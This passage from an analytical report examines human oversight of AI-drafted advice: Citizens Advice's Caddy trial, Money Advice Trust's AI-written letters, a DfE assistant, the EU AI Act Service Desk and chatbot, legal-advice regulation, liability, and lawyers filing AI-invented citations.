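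This puts a human in the loop in the strict sense. The client also talks only to the adviser, who can ask about facts the client didn't mention. But the supervisor presumably knows only what the adviser typed. If the adviser forgot to say that the son has a job, the supervisor may approve an answer that is right only if the son has no job.

### What an 80% approval rate means

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial. Its summary, *Caddy*, reports that 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and that the whole process took about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results come from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's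 problem.

Neither account explains how many advisers took part, how i.AI assigned them to the groups, or what help the control group had. Neither mentions an independent check of the answers. Stanford Justice Innovation nevertheless equates approval with accuracy, writing that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times".

An approval rate depends on the supervisors as well as the tool. These invented figures show what could happen to 100 drafts:

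| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected | Approval rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful supervisors | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| Weaker tool, average supervisors | 20 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 8 |
| Weaker tool, tired supervisors | 20 | 6 | 4 | 90% | 14 |

The first two services have the same approval rate, though one of them sends out eight wrong answers. In the third, the approval rate rises after supervisors stop reading carefully. An operator that tracks only the approval rate would conclude that its tool had improved.

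The advisers' confidence doesn't settle the matter either. Confidence was a poor guide in Cauble's tax survey, and advisers have good reason to feel sure of an answer their supervisor has just approved. A better measure would be whether the client's problem was resolved, but here the advisers judged that themselves, probably before anyone could know.

Later accounts also make the results sound slightly stronger. According to i.AI's 2026 page *Building better frontline services*, Caddy "doubled the confidence advisers had in their responses". The trial found that twice as many advisers reported confidence, which is a different result. The same page puts the time saving at half, while Stanford Justice Innovation's figures show a drop from ten minutes to four, a saving of 60%.

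i.AI knows that such trials are difficult. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), it describes people in control groups borrowing colleagues' laptops so that they could use the tool under test. That would make a tool look less useful than it is, and i.AI suggests assigning whole teams instead of individuals. It also suggests non-inferiority testing, which checks that a new process is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This would suit Caddy well. Specialists who don't know which group an answer came from could mark a sample from both groups, and Citizens Advice could decide beforehand how many extra errors it would accept in return for faster answers.

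The same unit's Medguard project comes closer to this in medicine. Experts reviewed 277 cases in which an AI system had looked for prescribing problems in real patient records. The system detected all the known problems but raised false alarms in 17% of patients. It both identified every relevant issue and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases, mostly because it reasoned poorly about the individual patient, which an approval rate would not have shown.

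### From checking every answer to checking some

In March 2025, Citizens Advice's stated principles for Caddy required a supervisor to review every response. Some advisers wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases because they were still waiting for supervisors. The team was considering allowing this for experienced advisers. It also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that could go out without review, and perhaps a chatbot for clients with basic questions.

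By 2026 more than 40 offices were using Caddy and over 70 were on a waiting list. i.AI had also changed its description of the tool, which now "routes responses for human checks when needed". i.AI doesn't explain on its page what triggers a check. It reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, but this measures whether they like the tool and isn't comparable with the 80% of drafts that passed review.

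Checking fewer answers could well be sensible, since a supervisor who approves routine answers all day has less time for the hard ones. The result depends on how the service picks which answers to check. A question about a familiar topic may seem low-risk but contain an unusual fact. The answer bank has a similar weakness, as with Emma's vetted answer about the eight-month absence.

The Caddy team traced some of the failures to vague questions and others to using only two websites, which didn't always cover specialised debt and welfare cases. Follow-up questions and more sources should help. The trial took place before March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so the share of wrong drafts is probably lower now, which makes the remaining errors harder to spot.

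If Caddy gets a version for clients, they will have to check its answers themselves. The UK government has already tested a chatbot for the public. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that users appreciated features that make it easy to check an answer against its source. A link helps clients confirm what a page says, but they may not know that a different page applies to them.

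### Letters that advisers check against their own calls

The Money Advice Trust, the charity that runs the UK's National Debtline, has published much more detailed results. After a call, clients get a "confirmation of advice" letter setting out the advice and next steps. The standard letters come from templates. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, reports complaints from across the sector that such letters are too long, complex and generic. The trust used a language model to write a personalised letter from the call transcript and the client's record.

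It ran two pilots with 20 advisers each. The advisers read letters about the advice they had given, answered four questions about each letter and rated it green, amber or red. The percentages below come from Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026).

| Problem the adviser found | Pilot 1 (191 letters) | Pilot 2 (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| The letter misreports the advice | 27.2% | 18.9% |
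| Something is missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Something should not be there | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| The language is inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| No problem on any question | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The trust reports that over 45% of the letters were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. These figures are advisers' ratings of pilot letters, not counts of letters sent. In the second pilot, about 70 letters misreported the advice. Such a letter could tell someone to pay the wrong debt first.

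The advisers' colour ratings were more favourable than their answers to the questions. They rated 48.1% of letters green, slightly more than the 46.2% with no problem, and only 7.3% red, meaning that a quick edit would not fix them. If these ratings cover the second pilot, at least 11.6% of the letters misreported the advice but still got a green or amber rating. Most of those were probably amber, since a wrong figure can take seconds to correct once an adviser notices it.

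An adviser who took the call is much more likely than a supervisor who wasn't there to notice when the letter doesn't match it, because they know what the client told them and what they advised. But they are a poor check on the advice itself. If they told the client something wrong and the letter repeats it faithfully, the letter passes. They may also find omissions hard to spot, because they have to remember something that isn't on the page. This may help explain why the share of letters with something missing didn't fall between the pilots.

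The time saving is smaller than the headline suggests, because an adviser has to read every letter to find out which ones are ready to send. To avoid this, the trust would need a reliable way to pick out the good letters, and the pilots didn't test one. The pilots also didn't test whether clients do better with personal letters, which the trust plans to study by comparing groups of clients. The trust's open questions include "How good is good enough?" and how much human oversight the finished service will have.

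### An assistant for the experts at the Department for Education

England's Department for Education tried having the specialist use the tool instead. A central team writes guidance on delivering policy and answers questions from regional officers, who are generalists. Each question goes to the team member who knows the subject best. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE*, by dxw, the digital agency that worked on the project, describes a three-month test of whether an AI assistant could help these experts reply accurately in less time.

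The project team built two assistants that answered from selected guidance and linked to the relevant sections. In moderated sessions, officers first commented on the answers to old questions. After some improvements, the officers used the assistant on incoming questions for two weeks and kept a diary.

The assistant was good at finding the right passage in long documents. It couldn't answer questions that depended on judgement, local circumstances or a conversation with another team, because the guidance didn't contain the answers. It also did worse when its documents covered many parts of a complicated subject. It saved no time on simple questions, because people already knew the answers.

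Even on the hard questions, the assistant was of some use because it could give the expert the relevant national guidance, which the expert then applied to the local situation. For the AI Act, a similar tool would collect the Commission's examples of recruitment software and the relevant parts of the product manual, and a lawyer would decide whether sorting files is a narrow procedural task.

dxw gives no error rates or time measurements, and it was reporting on its own project. Its account is most useful as a description of which questions failed and why. It also found that experts and generalists need different answers. The formal style with precise references suited the experts, but generalists found it hard to use, so a later version used different voices for different parts of an answer. A service that sends the same text to the reviewer and the client may therefore suit only one of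 them.

### Asking the European Commission

Caddy automatically sends questions to its supervisors, but users have to decide to contact the AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission launched in October 2025.

If the maker of the file sorter doubts a "high-risk" result from the Commission's Compliance Checker, it can submit a question through an online form, according to *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The firm signs in with an EU Login account and fills in the form in any official EU language. It can ask about the Act's scope, the classification of its system, its own role, its duties or the deadlines. It gets an acknowledgement by email and a reply later.

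A team of experts working closely with the Commission's AI Office replies to questions, but these experts need not be Commission officials. MLex's *EU Commission opens tender for AI Act service desk* (2025) reports that the Commission sought an outside contractor to run the desk until August 2027, with a possible extension to 2028. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk rules, so without an extension the contract would end about four months before the rules for Annex III systems start, when many companies will need the desk most.

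The reply probably has little legal weight. The European Commission's *Legal notice* for the desk's website describes the information there as general, disclaims liability for it and refers anyone who needs specific advice to a qualified professional. It doesn't mention individual emails, which do concern a specific case, but it also contains nothing like the IRS's letter rulings or HMRC's promise to stand by a result. The firm should still keep the reply, because it could show a national authority that the firm asked in good faith and described its product accurately.

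The launch announcement sets no target for replies, and figures on the number of questions or the usual wait are hard to find. The nearest comparison is the European Commission's helpdesk for the Data Act, an EU law on access to data and its use. The *Data Act Legal Helpdesk* page says its team will review each question and aim to reply within 15 working days. Complex questions may take longer, so the people with the strongest reason to ask an expert may wait longest. Such waits are reasonable for a company planning a product, but an engineer halfway through a questionnaire is likely to pick an answer rather than wait.

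Published answers help people who never send in a question. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page draws on questions from webinars and submissions from stakeholders. If the desk added anonymised replies about borderline products, one expert's answer could help many companies. The collected replies would be much like the catalogue of examples that Schnitzer and colleagues recommend.

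The Commission has also planned a chatbot for the same platform. Its *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095* specifies a chatbot that explains the Act to small companies, including how it classifies AI systems, and gives sources for every answer. The chatbot must detect and decline requests for individual legal opinions or compliance assessments, which will be difficult to distinguish from requests for information. A small company is much more likely to type "Is our CV sorter high-risk?", which is arguably a request for an opinion, than "Is CV-sorting software high-risk?", which is a request for information.

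The chatbot must be able to pass users to a human, but only if they explicitly ask, and the Commission can switch this feature off. Few users opened the expert's contact details in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, so a handover that depends on the user asking may miss many of the people who need it. High take-up would also be a problem, because the chatbot has to cope with peaks of 5,000 queries an hour. If 1% of those led to a request for a human, the experts would receive 50 questions an hour.

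### Who is allowed to give the answer

Rules that reserve legal advice to qualified people sometimes limit which of these designs a charity or company can choose. One way to comply is to offer general information and decline to assess individual cases. The Commission wants its chatbot to do this, though its reasons may have more to do with liability and its role as an enforcer.

Caddy puts an authorised person between the software and the client. This matters most for immigration advice, because giving it in the UK without authorisation is a criminal offence. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice explained at an event, reported in the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations' *Building Caddy*, that Caddy doesn't itself provide advice. A supervisor who works under the organisation's immigration accreditation validates each answer. For immigration questions, the supervisor's approval is part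 of what makes the service lawful, so anyone planning to let advisers approve answers themselves would have to consider whether those advisers are authorised too.

A company can also become a law firm. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. The client has to approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and the firm's solicitors are accountable for its work. The ban on case law is sensible because lawyers who use language models have most often been embarrassed by errors in case law. A similar ban would be harder to apply to advice on the AI Act, where the doubtful questions are about interpretation.

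Utah's Supreme Court instead changed the rules in 2020 by setting up a regulatory "sandbox", in which approved companies can offer legal services otherwise off limits to them, including through software, while regulators monitor complaints. This can produce evidence that a ban would not, particularly if regulators compare services with different amounts of lawyer involvement. But clients complain only about harm they notice. In Blank and Osofsky's example, the parents who paid tax on their daughter's scholarship would have had no reason to complain.

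### Who is liable for a wrong answer

A lawyer who gives advice is responsible for it, even if software drafted it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position in the United States. The professional rules require lawyers to be diligent and to be competent, which includes understanding the risks of the technology they use. Senior lawyers must supervise the people who work for them. A client who sues for malpractice has to show that the lawyer breached the standard of care and that the breach caused a loss. Relying on legal authorities that an AI tool invented, without checking them, can be evidence of a breach.

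Claims against the software's maker are less certain. Restrepo and colleagues find no settled product-liability rule for legal research tools. They see a sign that such claims may become possible in a New York case against ByteDance, where a court let claims about an algorithm's design go ahead.

Liability gives the recruitment firm a practical reason to pay for a specialist's opinion, even if a tool would probably give the same answer. The firm is responsible to the authorities for its classification either way. If a lawyer's advice was negligent, the firm may be able to recover some of its loss, depending on national law and its contract. If it relied on the Commission's free checker, it would probably bear the whole loss. But a lawyer who is liable has a reason to be cautious, and may call a product high-risk when it isn't. The client then pays for compliance work it didn't need and is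 unlikely to find out.

### Invented citations

Liability often fails to make lawyers check their citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawyer's brief cited six court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers vouched for the opinions when the court asked about them, and the judge imposed sanctions for bad faith. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. A senior barrister in Australia apologised for citing non-existent judgments in a murder case, and a lawyer in Massachusetts tried to blame interns for similar errors.

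After the first cases, several US bar associations published guidance that lawyers must understand these tools before using them for clients. The problem continued, and a federal appeals court dealt with another such case, *Fletcher v. Experian*, in 2026. Together with the database of fictitious citations mentioned earlier, these cases are good evidence that professional duty alone doesn't guarantee checking. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many lawyers used the same tools and checked every case. Penalties also vary. In *United States v. Cohen*, the court imposed no sanctions because it did not find bad faith.

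Restrepo and colleagues argue that spot checks are dangerous because a lawyer may come to trust a model after several correct paragraphs, and the model can then invent a case. They illustrate this with a toy language model in which short lists of numbers represent four types of content: facts, correct analysis, an unsettled legal question and fabrication. At each step, the toy model picks the type that best matches a weighted average of everything so far. It produces correct analysis for six steps and a fabrication at the seventh.

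The paper attributes the fabrication to the unsettled question in the prompt, which would suggest that reviewers should concentrate on unsettled law. But by the paper's own numbers, the question delays fabrication. Fabrication overtakes correct analysis when a weighted sum turns positive. Before weighting, each piece of correct analysis adds 0.08 to that sum, and each piece of the unsettled question subtracts 0.12. Without the question, fabrication comes after two correct steps instead of six. Real models may still fabricate most often on unsettled law, but this model doesn't provide evidence of that. The advice to check every citation still holds, because one invented case can ruin a brief.

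Some courts now ask lawyers to disclose their use of AI. The Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. The judge then knows to look carefully, but the lawyer can add the notice without having checked anything. Caddy's software at least holds an answer until somebody approves it, and a law firm could similarly block a filing until a second person has opened every cited case.

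Courts also have a safeguard that compliance advice lacks, because the other side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up every citation. Several of the invented citations were discovered this way. Nobody has a similar reason to check the file sorter's classification. If the tool gets it wrong and the specialist misses the error, the error may stay in the firm's records until an authority asks for them.
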